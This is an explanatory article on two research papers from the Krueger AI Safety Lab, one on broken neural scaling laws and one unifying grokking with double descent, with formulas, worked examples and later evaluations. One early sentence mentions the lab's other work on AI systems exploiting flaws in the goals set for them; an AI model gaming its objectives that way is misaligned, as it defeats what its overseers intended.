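# Krueger AI Safety Lab research on scaling laws, grokking and learning dynamics

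## The research group, its two papers and the phenomena they study

The Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL) was a research group at the University of Cambridge, led by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, that worked on the safety of advanced AI systems. In 2022 Krueger co-wrote two papers there on how a neural network's performance changes as the network grows or trains for longer. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for predicting the results of large networks from those of smaller ones, even where the trend changes along the way. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) argued that the same process produces two unusual learning curves. In double descent, a network's results on new data get worse for a while before they improve again. In grokking, a network that at first seems only to have memorised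 its examples starts to handle new ones after much more training.

### The group and its collaborators

Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge from 2021 to 2024, and his group was part of the university's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. His University of Cambridge profile lists the group's subjects as deep learning, AI safety and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. It also lists an interest in how networks learn and generalise, which covers the two papers. Much of the group's other work dealt more directly with misbehaviour, such as AI systems exploiting flaws in the goals people set for them. In a 2023 University of Cambridge interview, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, Krueger said that preventing unintended behaviour requires a better understanding of how systems generalise from limited training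 data.

The group started with fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them state of the art, according to *David Krueger*, the page for a $200,000 start-up grant of February 2021. Much of the work in the two papers suited limited hardware. Caballero and colleagues tested image recognition using a benchmark of scaling results that another team had already released, and Davies and colleagues mostly trained two-layer networks.

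"Krueger lab research" is a loose label for either paper, since both were collaborations across institutions. Ethan Caballero, the first author of *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, was at McGill University and Mila, the AI research institute in Montréal. Kshitij Gupta and Irina Rish were at Mila and the University of Montreal, and Krueger was the only author from Cambridge. He and Caballero had already worked together, with others, on a 2021 paper about how models handle unfamiliar data, which is listed in *David Krueger*, a profile by CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that funds his present chair. The authors posted *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* in October 2022 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2023.

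The grokking paper, *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had two equal first authors, Xander Davies at Harvard and Lauro Langosco at Cambridge. They presented it at a safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 and posted it online in March 2023. According to his profile at the research programme MATS, Davies now leads a team at the UK AI Security Institute that attacks AI models' safeguards in order to strengthen them.

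KASL was still advertising paid internships at Cambridge in January 2024 (Krueger AI Safety Lab, *Krueger Lab AI Safety Internship 2024*, 2024), and ERA, a Cambridge fellowship programme, named the lab as a partner for that summer. Krueger left Cambridge the same year. IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium, dates his assistant professorship at the Université de Montréal from 2024, and Mila lists him as a core academic member. He is on leave for 2026 and is not taking new students. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. His work on scaling has continued. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, May 2026), which Krueger and Rish again co-wrote, extends the 2022 formula to several quantities at once.

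### Training data, test data, loss and accuracy

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps, each meant to make the network's answers to some of the examples in its training data slightly less wrong. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. Researchers hold back other examples of the same kind, called test data, because a network with enough parameters can fit its training data perfectly and still be useless on anything else.

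Davies and colleagues used division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, as hours do on a clock. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. With 97 possible dividends and 96 possible divisors (zero is excluded), the full table has 9,312 entries. A network trained on half of them could memorise those 4,656 answers one by one. It would then score 100% on the training data but about 1% on the test data (the other half), no better than guessing. Or it could generalise by learning to do something equivalent to division, and then it would also get the test entries right. The training score is the same in both cases, so only the test score can distinguish memorising from generalising.

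Researchers mainly measure performance by accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. Loss is finer-grained because it also takes account of confidence. The network assigns a probability to each of the 97 possible answers, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right one. The loss is 4.57 if the network spreads its probability evenly, 0.69 if it puts half on the right answer, and 0.01 if it puts 99% there. If the network is confident of a wrong answer and gives the right one a probability of one in ten thousand, the loss is 9.2, about twice that of blind guessing, but accuracy counts this as a single wrong answer. Loss can therefore rise steeply while accuracy hardly changes. This matters for grokking, which looks quite different on the two measures.

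### The power law and how to extend it

Large training runs are expensive, and researchers can't yet test methods on future computers, so they train small networks and use the measurements to predict the results of larger runs. A scaling law is a formula that relates performance to scale, which can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the amount of computation or the number of training steps. The simplest scaling law is a power law, y = b·x^(−c), where x is the scale, y is the error or loss, and b and c are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

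Here is an invented example in which each tenfold increase in data halves the error:

| Training examples | Test error | Logarithm of examples | Logarithm of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 3 | −0.40 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 4 | −0.70 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 5 | −1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% (predicted) | 6 | −1.30 |

On ordinary axes the error drops by 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5, and the curve seems to be levelling off. Plotting the logarithms instead gives a straight line that drops by 0.30 for every step of 1 to the right. The same is true of any power law, because taking logarithms of both sides turns y = b·x^(−c) into log y = log b − c·log x, a line with slope −c. In the table c is about 0.30 and b is 3.2. Extending the line through the first three rows predicts the fourth.

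The slope also helps in choosing between methods. Imagine a rival method that starts at 30% error with 1,000 examples but sheds only a third of its error with each tenfold increase. It is ahead at 1,000 examples, level at 10,000 and behind from then on. Anyone who compared the two at the smallest size would pick the wrong one. Caballero and colleagues give this as a main reason to want good forecasts, since the methods that do best at small scale are often no longer the best at large scale. (They have a safety reason too: a forecast might give warning of new abilities.)

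They credit Corinna Cortes and colleagues with first fitting such a law to multilayer networks, in 1994, with the size of the training set as x. The 1994 version adds a constant for the error that no amount of data removes, so the line flattens as it nears that floor. Later teams found that the same form held over many orders of magnitude and also worked for model size. Jared Kaplan and colleagues brought scaling laws into the mainstream in 2020 and applied the form to computation. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, describes how later studies, including one by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, showed that many large models had been trained on too little data for their size. A line fitted to model size alone can therefore mislead if the training set does not grow too.

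All of this relies on the slope staying the same beyond the last measurement. Caballero and colleagues accept that it typically does for test loss on data like the training data, "but not always!" Performance is harder to predict on downstream tasks, which researchers use to test a model after training and which differ from its training objective. It may stay flat over a wide range of scale and then improve steeply. Researchers call an ability emergent if it seems to appear abruptly in this way as scale increases. The 2022 formula handles such changes by smoothly joining several power laws, each with its own slope.

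### Double descent

Statistics textbooks suggest that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. A model with too few parameters cannot capture the regularities in its data, so it does badly on both training and test data. Adding parameters at first lowers both errors. Past some point, the model can also fit accidental features of its training examples, and test error rises while training error keeps falling. On this account, the best model size would be at the bottom of the U, where test error is lowest.

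In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues coined the name double descent for a pattern in how a model's test error changes as it gains parameters. Training error falls until it reaches zero at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model fits every training example. Test error falls at first and then rises as the model approaches the threshold, as textbooks predict, but beyond the threshold it can fall a second time. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reproduces the effect with simple networks of increasing width that learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs.

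Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues then showed that test error can also fall, rise and fall again as a fixed network is trained for longer. The curve is called model-wise double descent when plotted against network size and epoch-wise double descent when plotted against training time. *Omnigrok* (2022), a paper on grokking, adds that the curve can also appear as the amount of data or the strength of regularisation varies. Regularisation covers any measure that restrains a network from fitting its training data too closely. The effect of data is perhaps the strangest, since over some range a network given more examples does worse.

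Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that suitable regularisation is expected to remove double descent, and that developers routinely apply it, for instance by stopping training early. They note that the effect is generally absent from the best-known scaling studies of language models, including those of Kaplan and Hoffmann. Double descent is therefore weak evidence that the next large language model will get worse before it gets better, but much better evidence that a performance curve can change direction, which a simple power law cannot do.

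### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022, in small networks that learned arithmetic tables like the one above. Training accuracy reaches 100% early on, while test accuracy stays close to chance for a long time. Most people would stop the run at this point, because by the usual standards the network has memorised its examples and the run has failed. If training continues, test accuracy eventually climbs, often abruptly, to 100% or close to it.

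Davies and colleagues repeated the experiment on division modulo 97 and plotted a single run in three ways. Their networks were small transformers, the design behind today's language models, and they typically trained them for 400,000 steps. The plot of ordinary accuracy shows the curve just described. The second plot shows accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which magnifies differences near zero and reveals a small early bump where test accuracy rises above chance, then sinks again before the main rise. The bump is also visible in the results of Power and colleagues, who did not remark on it. The third plot shows that test loss falls a little, rises sharply at about the time the network fits its training data, and falls again much later. The network therefore becomes more confident in its wrong answers during the long flat stretch in accuracy.

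The loss curve in grokking has the general shape of double descent. Power and colleagues nevertheless considered the two distinct, because in grokking the improvement comes far beyond the interpolation threshold. Davies and colleagues disagree that the length of this delay makes grokking a different kind of phenomenon.

Grokking may be even rarer outside the laboratory than double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that it occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. They add that on other kinds of data, researchers have had to induce it by starting the network with much larger parameters than usual, and that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed when they wrote. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a later report by Li and colleagues of grokking during the training of large language models.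 Part of the disagreement may be over the word, because grokking has no strict definition of how long the delay must be, how perfect the training score or how sudden the jump. The clearest examples, with a long plateau and then a late jump to a perfect score, still come mainly from small networks trained on arithmetic.

Both papers are about when more scale or more training changes what a network does. Caballero and colleagues fit a formula to the scaling curve, which requires no account of what happens inside the network. Davies and colleagues suppose that a network learns different ways of classifying its inputs at different speeds, and they do not try to forecast when a given network will improve. Both papers treat size and training time as comparable variables. The x in the scaling formula can stand for either one, and Davies and colleagues explicitly claim that a network changes in similar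 ways as either increases.

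## Broken neural scaling laws: the formula and how well it extrapolates

A broken neural scaling law (BNSL) has a smooth bend, called a break, wherever one power law gives way to the next. With one break, the formula of Caballero and colleagues is

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1·f1)

and every further break multiplies in another bracket with constants of its own. For n breaks it is

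y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏(1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

where i runs from 1 to n and the sign ∏ is an instruction to multiply the brackets together. As before, x is the scale, but y can be any measure of performance.

| Constant | What it sets | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| a | The limit that y approaches however large x becomes | 0 |
| b | The height of the curve | 1 |
| c0 | The steepness of the first segment | 0.1 |
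| c1 | How much steeper the curve becomes at the break | 0.4 |
| d1 | The scale at which the break occurs | 1,000 |
| f1 | The sharpness of the break (smaller is sharper) | 0.2 |

The bracket works like a switch. When x is far below d1, the fraction x/d1 raised to a high power is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and changes nothing. When x is far above d1, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible. What remains is (x/d1)^(−c1), because f1 cancels out, and the curve is again a power law, now with exponent c0 + c1. In the example the exponent goes from 0.1 to 0.5:

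| x | First power law alone | BNSL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

Anyone who extended the first line to 100,000 would predict an error more than six times the true one. They would see no sign of the break in measurements up to 100, because at 100 the bracket changes y by less than one part in a million.

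The constant f1 matters only near the break. With f1 = 0.2, the curve is within 0.3% of its second straight line by x = 2,000, whereas with f1 = 1 it would still be 15% away. The constant c1 can also be negative. If it were −0.4 here, the curve would rise after x = 1,000, and a further break with a large enough positive constant would bring it down again, producing the shape of double descent.

### What earlier formulas cannot draw

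Caballero and colleagues compare BNSL with four older formulas, which they call M1 to M4. In the notation used here, with every constant positive or zero, they are:

- M1: y = b·x^(−c)
- M2: y = a + b·x^(−c)
- M3: y = a + b·(1/x + g)^c
- M4: (y − a)/(h − y)^k = b·x^(−c)

M1 is the simple power law, and M2 adds a floor. In M3, the constant g flattens the curve at large scale. In M4, h is the score of random guessing, and k controls how long the curve stays near that score.

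None of the four functions, M1 to M4, can fall, rise and fall again. The slope of M1 and M2 is −bc·x^(−c−1), and the slope of M3 is the same expression times (1 + gx)^(c−1). Since b, c and x are positive, these slopes are negative everywhere. M4 gives x as a function of y, so each value of y has exactly one x. A curve that falls and then rises has the same y at two or more values of x, so M4 cannot produce one.

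Some performance curves also have an inflection point on ordinary axes. Test error may stay almost flat, then fall faster and faster, and only later level off; the inflection is the point where the fall stops accelerating. M1, M2 and M3 cannot produce this shape either. Their second derivative is bc(c + 1)·x^(−c−2) for M1 and M2, and bc·x^(−c−2)·(1 + gx)^(c−2)·(c + 1 + 2gx) for M3. Both are always positive, so the descent only becomes gentler. M4 can have an inflection. For example, with a = 1/4, h = 3/4, b = k = 1 and c = 2, it is y = 1/4 + 1/(2(1 + x²)), which drops from 3/4 towards 1/4 and has its inflection at x of about 0.58. The BNSL example above has two inflections, because its descent becomes gentler until x is about 600, steeper until about 1,100, and then gentler again.

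The formula was not new. Caballero and colleagues say they were inspired by the smoothly broken power laws that astrophysicists commonly use. They also point to a 2021 paper on transfer learning by Danny Hernandez and colleagues, which contains an equation equivalent to a one-break BNSL once a constant is added. Hernandez and colleagues mentioned the equation in passing, for model size only, and did not fit it to data.

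### Fitting the curve and scoring the forecast

A one-break BNSL has six constants, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues first search a grid of possible values for the set that best matches the measured points, then refine that set with a standard curve-fitting routine.

Fitting the formula also requires choosing the number of breaks. The recommended method is to hold out the few largest of the points available for fitting, fit the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keep the number that best predicts the held-out points. The same test can be used to choose where to crop the data. Points before a sharp break often carry no useful information about the curve after it, so dropping them and fitting a simpler formula to the rest can work better. Both choices are made without the points used to score the final forecast.

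Those points lie at larger scales than any used for fitting. The score is the root mean squared log error, which averages the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and true values. When errors are small, the score is roughly the typical proportional error, so 0.02 means predictions are typically off by about 2%.

The main test used a benchmark that Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released with M4. Its 72 vision tasks combine four image collections, six networks and three settings for how many labelled examples a network gets for the new task. The scale is the number of images used in the network's original training. BNSL gave the best forecast on 50 of the 72 tasks (69.44%), and M4 came next with ten. On the 20 language tasks, BNSL was best on 15 (75%), while M1 and M3 were best on two each.

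BNSL did far better on some collections than on others. It won 15 of 18 tasks on ImageNet, but on Caltech101 it won eight, tied one and lost nine. The worst losses came with MLP mixers, a type of neural network. In four cases BNSL's error was between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of the plain power law M1, including one where the errors were 0.193 and 0.083. Among the language tasks, the largest relative loss was on converting units after one example, where BNSL's error was about seven times M3's.

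Caballero and colleagues also show forecasts in many other areas, from robotics to game-playing, but for most of them give no score for a rival method. One forecast extends to more than 100,000 times the largest scale used for fitting. OpenAI had published results for eight sizes of its language model GPT-3, so they fitted the seven smallest and predicted the largest. They present tasks on which this worked, but say that on many others the results vary too much between training runs for seven points to be enough for a forecast.

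*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* includes two plots of double descent, both for transformers trained to translate. One shows test loss against network width, and fitting it requires two breaks. In both plots, the forecasts follow the held-out points, on curves that M1 to M4 cannot express. This shows that the formula can extrapolate double descent, but two plots are little evidence of how often it will.

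### The objection that it can fit anything

Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that BNSL can fit any smooth curve of one variable if it has enough segments, and a good fit would then be no evidence for the formula. They therefore judge it by extrapolation. A formula that was merely flexible would overfit the points it had seen, and should predict the other points less accurately than M1 and M2. They add that a small number of breaks is usually enough.

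This is a good reply for the benchmark, but it does not support the stronger view in their ethics statement, where they put "relatively high probability" on smoothly broken power laws being the true form of neural scaling. Their formula beat four older ones on most tasks, but another could do better, and other groups have since tried several.

### Tests by other groups

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, compared all five formulas on the same 72 vision curves and on three further sets. They also built a rival of a different kind. It is a transformer trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves, which reads the start of a real curve and returns a range of likely continuations with their probabilities. Average errors were as follows (the M2 figure for ColPret leaves out a few fits that failed):

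| Method | Vision (72 curves) | Language (44) | ColPret, large language models (192) | Double descent (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| M2 | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| M3 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| M4 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| BNSL | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Trained transformer | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.034 |

On vision, BNSL wins many more tasks than its competitors, but its average error is barely lower because its few bad misses are very large. The fitting procedure matters too. The 18 Caltech101 scores that Caballero and colleagues published for BNSL average 0.077, but Lee and colleagues report 0.091 for the same curves. On ColPret, the largest set, BNSL did worst of all. On double descent, it had about half the error of M4, which is the best evidence so far that its extra flexibility is useful there.

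Lee and colleagues also point out that if the last segment BNSL was fitted to is rising, it predicts that the curve will rise forever, although in practice such curves nearly always turn down again. Their transformer avoids this because the artificial curves it was trained on always come down after a rise. Those curves also contain random breaks, an idea taken from BNSL that holds up better than BNSL's particular formula. Compared with training without breaks, training with them cut the error on vision from 0.038 to 0.032 and on double descent from 0.071 to 0.051, but made no difference on language.

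*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for BNSL. It trained a neural network to forecast how accurately a language model will answer test questions later in its training. A one-break BNSL had a higher error than this network on nine of the ten tasks listed. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, BNSL's average error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the network. The exception was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where BNSL's error was 5.2 points and the network's was 5.3. On model families absent from the fitting data, BNSL's error was about four times as high as on new runs of familiar models.

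But this test differed from the 2022 paper's benchmark, in which BNSL is fitted to the first part of a curve and used to predict the rest. Hu and colleagues used BNSL to convert loss into accuracy. They fitted one curve per task to many earlier training runs, then read off a new model's accuracy from its average loss. They gave BNSL none of the new model's own accuracies, while the trained network got the first fifth of them. BNSL did have the advantage of being given the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. The fourfold rise in error therefore mostly reflects the fact that two families of models can have the same loss and different accuracies. The error of the logistic curve, a standard S-shaped formula that they used in the same way, rose about as much, and it beat BNSL on six of the ten tasks.

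In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) found a clear break in the scaling of networks that predict how metals respond to light. They trained the networks on seven dataset sizes, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials. The break came between about 27,000 and 52,000 materials, depending on the network. The scaling exponent was 0.15 to 0.18 before the break and 0.38 to 0.42 after it, so ten times more data removes about a third of the error before the break and about 60% after it. A laboratory that extrapolated from only 20,000 materials would greatly underestimate the benefit of collecting more.

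Großmann and colleagues chose between formulas using a statistical criterion that penalises extra constants, which partly answers the flexibility objection. Their broken power law also has only three constants, because it fixes the sharpness (at f1 = 1) and has no floor. But they fitted all seven data points, so they did not test how well the formula forecasts new ones. For the number of parameters, an ordinary power law with a floor scored better on the same criterion.

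The robotics comparison, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), did test forecasting. It trained models to predict what a robot's cameras will record after a given movement, fitted four formulas to the models with up to 2 billion parameters, and used the formulas to predict the error of models with 4 and 8 billion. BNSL's forecasts were off by 0.0010 on recordings from a real robot and 0.0018 in simulated kitchens, compared with 0.0020 and 0.0037 for the ordinary power law. A "second-order" power law was the most accurate, off by 0.0006 and 0.0014, and it has four constants to BNSL's six. Its exponent changes steadily as computation grows, so its line on logarithmic axes curves throughout instead of bending at one place. A formula built from straight segments may not suit a trend that changes gradually.

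### Several quantities at once

Großmann and colleagues also found that the break in their data curve depended on network size. With about a million parameters the curve was a simple power law, and the break appeared only in larger networks. A formula with a single x cannot represent this dependence, or what happens when developers of large models change model size, data and training time together.

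In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues extend BNSL to several inputs at once. These can include the number of parameters, the amount of data, the number of training steps, the computation used to answer, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. With two inputs, each straight segment becomes a plane, and each break becomes a line where two planes meet, so the value of one input at which a break occurs can depend on the other input. The formula also has separate terms for inputs that can limit performance on their own, as when a huge network has too few examples to learn from.

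The authors also changed how they model curves that reverse direction. In the 2022 formula, the sharpness of such a break is free to take any value. The new formula instead adds a falling power law to a rising one:

y = b·x^(−c) + g·x^h

For example, with b = 1, g = 0.001 and c = h = 0.5, y falls from 0.32 at x = 10 to 0.06 at 1,000, then climbs back to 0.32 at 100,000. This is a special case of the old formula, with c1 = −(c + h) and f1 = 1/(c + h), so the size of the turn now determines its sharpness. The authors chose this form because every reversal they examined, whether from overfitting or a badly chosen learning rate, seemed to have this shape.

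"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" compares the new formula with five others. Two came from earlier work. One is the sum of two power laws that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams used, and the other is a version by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues for training that repeats its data. The other three were cut-down versions of the new formula. The full formula forecast best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and eight of nine language tasks, and cut-down versions forecast best on all the rest.

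The most useful comparison is with the simplest of these, BNSL extended to several inputs without the additive terms. It performed best on two vision tasks and no language tasks. The authors prove that, given enough breaks, it can approximate the same curves as the full formula, so the full formula's advantage must come from its built-in assumptions about which shapes are likely. This is a stronger answer to the flexibility objection than the 2022 paper had, though it rests on only 32 tasks.

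Fitting the new formula takes a lot of computation, because an optimiser runs for 20,000 steps from each of 20 random starting points. The number of breaks is chosen by validation, as before. The formula forecast well from as few as nine measured points, but this was on an artificial puzzle where each point could be the average of more than 100 training runs. It still needs measurements close to every break that it is to predict beyond. Zholus and colleagues included it in their robotics test with computation as the only input, so they did not test the feature that sets it apart. Its error was 1.4 thousandths on the real robot, worse than BNSL's, and 5.7 thousandths in the simulated kitchens, worse than the ordinary power law's.

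## Grokking and double descent as patterns learned at different speeds

A formula can fit a double descent curve without explaining why the curve changes direction. Davies and colleagues propose an explanation based on two claims about "patterns", their term for the distinct mechanisms a network uses to classify inputs, such as a memorised list of answers or a rule of thumb.

Claim 1 of "Unifying Grokking and Double Descent" is that both grokking and epoch-wise double descent occur when training eventually favours slow patterns that generalise well, but the model first learns faster patterns that generalise poorly. Claim 2 is that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. If so, grokking should also appear when networks of different sizes are compared, which nobody had yet shown.

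### The model, worked by hand

The model gives each pattern i a probability p_i(t) of classifying a training example correctly at time t:

p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i(t − b_i)))

This is an S-shaped curve that climbs from near zero to a ceiling γ_i, the pattern's final strength, and reaches half that height at time b_i. The constant α_i sets how steep the climb is. A pattern goes from 2% to 98% of its ceiling in time 8/α_i.

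The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. The patterns succeed or fail independently, so

training accuracy = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

Test accuracy requires another constant for each pattern, g_i, which says how well the pattern generalises, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The formula is

test accuracy = Σ P_A · G(A)

where A runs over every possible set of patterns, P_A is the probability that exactly the patterns in A succeed, and G(A) is the average of their g values. The exception is a preferred pattern. Wherever it is in A, its own g replaces the average. The preference stands for the network's inductive biases, the tendencies that lead it to one solution rather than another when both fit the data.

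Davies and colleagues use three patterns: a fast heuristic that generalises well, a somewhat slower overfitting pattern that generalises poorly, and a slow preferred pattern that generalises well. For a worked example, let g be 1 for the heuristic and the slow pattern and 0 for the overfitting pattern. Suppose also that the overfitting pattern eventually fits every training example, and that the model finishes learning each pattern before it starts the next.

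If the heuristic now has a strength of 0.6 and the slow pattern 0.8, test accuracy is 0.6 when only the heuristic has been learned. Once the overfitting pattern is learned too, 60% of examples have two successful patterns, one that generalises and one that does not, so accuracy on them averages 0.5. The other 40% have only the overfitting pattern and score 0, which brings test accuracy down to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The slow pattern then takes over 80% of examples and gets them all right, while the remaining 20% still average 0.3, so test accuracy rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86.

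Changing the strengths to 0.02 and 1 turns this double descent into grokking:

| Patterns learned so far | Training accuracy (0.6 and 0.8) | Test accuracy (0.6 and 0.8) | Training accuracy (0.02 and 1) | Test accuracy (0.02 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Heuristic, overfitting | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The speeds determine only when the model reaches each row of the table, while the values in the last row depend on the preference. Without that preference, 98% of examples in the grokking case would have two successful patterns, one right and one wrong on new data, and their accuracy would average one half. The other 2% would have all three patterns and average two thirds. Test accuracy would stall at 0.50, however long training continued. In the double descent case, it would end at 0.54, below where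 it started.

Whether the model gets an input right depends on whether that input was in the training set, whereas a real network's answer depends only on the input and the parameters. Davies and colleagues acknowledge this difference and accept it in order to represent memorisation. A more serious limitation is that nothing in the model determines its constants, so it assumes that the slow pattern is learned late and preferred without explaining why.

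### The experiments on modular division

To test Claim 2, Davies and colleagues repeated their division experiment with transformers of many widths (the width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each symbol), again training each for 400,000 steps. As width increases, test loss falls a little, rises steeply around the width at which networks start to fit the training data, and then drops quickly. Over a range of widths, networks fit the training data but still do badly on test data. *To Grok Grokking* (2026), which proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a simple linear method with a penalty on large coefficients, credits Davies and colleagues with the first demonstration of this model-wise grokking. Their evidence comes from a single task and one type of network, and they smoothed the curves.

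They also looked for the heuristic pattern and found it in the small early bump in test accuracy. The networks learn almost at once that zero divided by anything is zero. If half the table is held out, about 48 test entries have a dividend of zero, and guessing gets roughly 48 of the others right. The total matches the peak they report of 96 correct answers, which is about 2% of the test set and twice the score of guessing alone.

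Accuracy on the other test entries then falls below chance. Davies and colleagues think this is probably because each possible answer occurs only once in the table for any dividend except zero. If 5 ÷ 2 = 51 is in the training data, then 51 is the wrong answer to every test entry that starts with 5. A network that favours answers it has already seen with a 5 will therefore do worse than one that guesses at random.

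### Two objections from Quintin Pope

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, raised two objections in 2023. One was that model-wise grokking needs no new idea to explain it, because larger models are already known to learn faster and generalise better in the same number of steps. If all networks went through the same stages, but wide ones did so faster, then after 400,000 steps the narrowest would not yet fit the training data, wider ones would have memorised it, and the widest would have generalised. A plot against width would therefore look like a plot against training time.

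One of the authors replied that this seemed right and that he saw nothing in the paper to contradict it. Claim 2 is only that the dynamics are similar, so the concession does not refute it, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence for any deeper similarity.

Pope also objected that "different speeds" redescribes the observation without explaining why some patterns are faster to learn, or why memorising is easier than generalising in one domain and harder in another. He compared it to saying that bricks fall because it is in their nature to move towards the ground. The author answered that the paper was meant to unify, which was more like noticing that bricks fall and rocks fall, and concluding that objects fall. He did not think the paper claimed to explain everything.

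I think a unification of this kind earns its keep if an intervention that works on one phenomenon also works on the other.

Some evidence supports this. Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Yilmaz found in 2020 that slowing down a network's faster-learning later layers could eliminate epoch-wise double descent. Ziming Liu and colleagues later sped up grokking in a similar way, by giving the early part of a small network a higher learning rate than the later part.

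Weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, fits this account less well. In work on double descent, it can stop a network from learning its slower features, but in grokking it makes the network reach the slow solution sooner. Davies and colleagues speculate that it does this by hindering memorisation.

### Why training favours the slower solution

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that training favours the generalising solution because it is more efficient. Like Davies and colleagues, whose paper they call the work most closely related to theirs, they start from a solution that generalises, that the network learns slowly, and that training favours.

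A network can lower its training loss by becoming more confident in its right answers, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay discourages large parameters by adding a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Suppose a memorising circuit (a mechanism inside the network) needs a norm of 40 to reach a certain confidence, and a generalising circuit needs only 20 to reach the same confidence. The penalty is then four times as large for the memorising circuit. After fitting all its training data, the network can therefore still reduce its total loss by shifting from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

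Varma and colleagues tested their proposed conditions for grokking in a simulation with two ready-made circuits. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient than the other, test loss never fell. When both circuits developed at the same speed, test loss fell immediately and there was no grokking.

Their theory also predicts that memorising becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because a memorising circuit has to store each additional example, while a general rule is equally efficient for any number of examples. Below some critical dataset size, memorising should therefore be more efficient. Varma and colleagues took networks that had already grokked addition modulo 113 and continued training them on only part of the data. With small enough subsets, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, which they called ungrokking. As they had predicted, the size at which this happened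 did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also looked for networks near the critical size that would end up with a mixture of both circuits, and at least six of 200 runs clearly did, including one that levelled off at 83% test accuracy.

These results do much more than redescribe grokking, and they give the preferred pattern a physical meaning that it lacks in the 2022 model. But networks can also grok without weight decay, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent, the standard training method, has an effect similar to that of weight decay. However, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and saw the parameter norm increase as the networks generalised, which is a difficulty for that suggestion too.

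Varma and colleagues also do not explain why generalising circuits develop more slowly, which was half of Pope's complaint. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still described the length of the delay as unresolved before proposing its own theory.

### Whether size can play the part of time

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues extended the idea of competing circuits to networks of different sizes. They found that larger networks can memorise more, but also need less data before the generalising circuit dominates. On addition modulo 113, a network with a hidden width of 64 generalised almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one with a width of 32 needed 4,000.

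With only 2,600 examples, the two trends together produced double descent. The smallest networks could not memorise all the examples and learned part of the rule. Networks with widths from 24 to 40 memorised them all but scored zero on new examples, and still larger networks partly recovered. The dip in accuracy disappeared with 4,000 examples or more. Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would bring it back, and when they replaced a + b with (a + b)², the dip at 3,000 examples became much deeper.

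They also saw model-wise grokking, and it too disappeared with more data. In their explanation, size affects which circuit eventually dominates, whereas under Claim 2 a larger network is further along a similar route. They wrote that the proposed duality between size and time still needed empirical verification.

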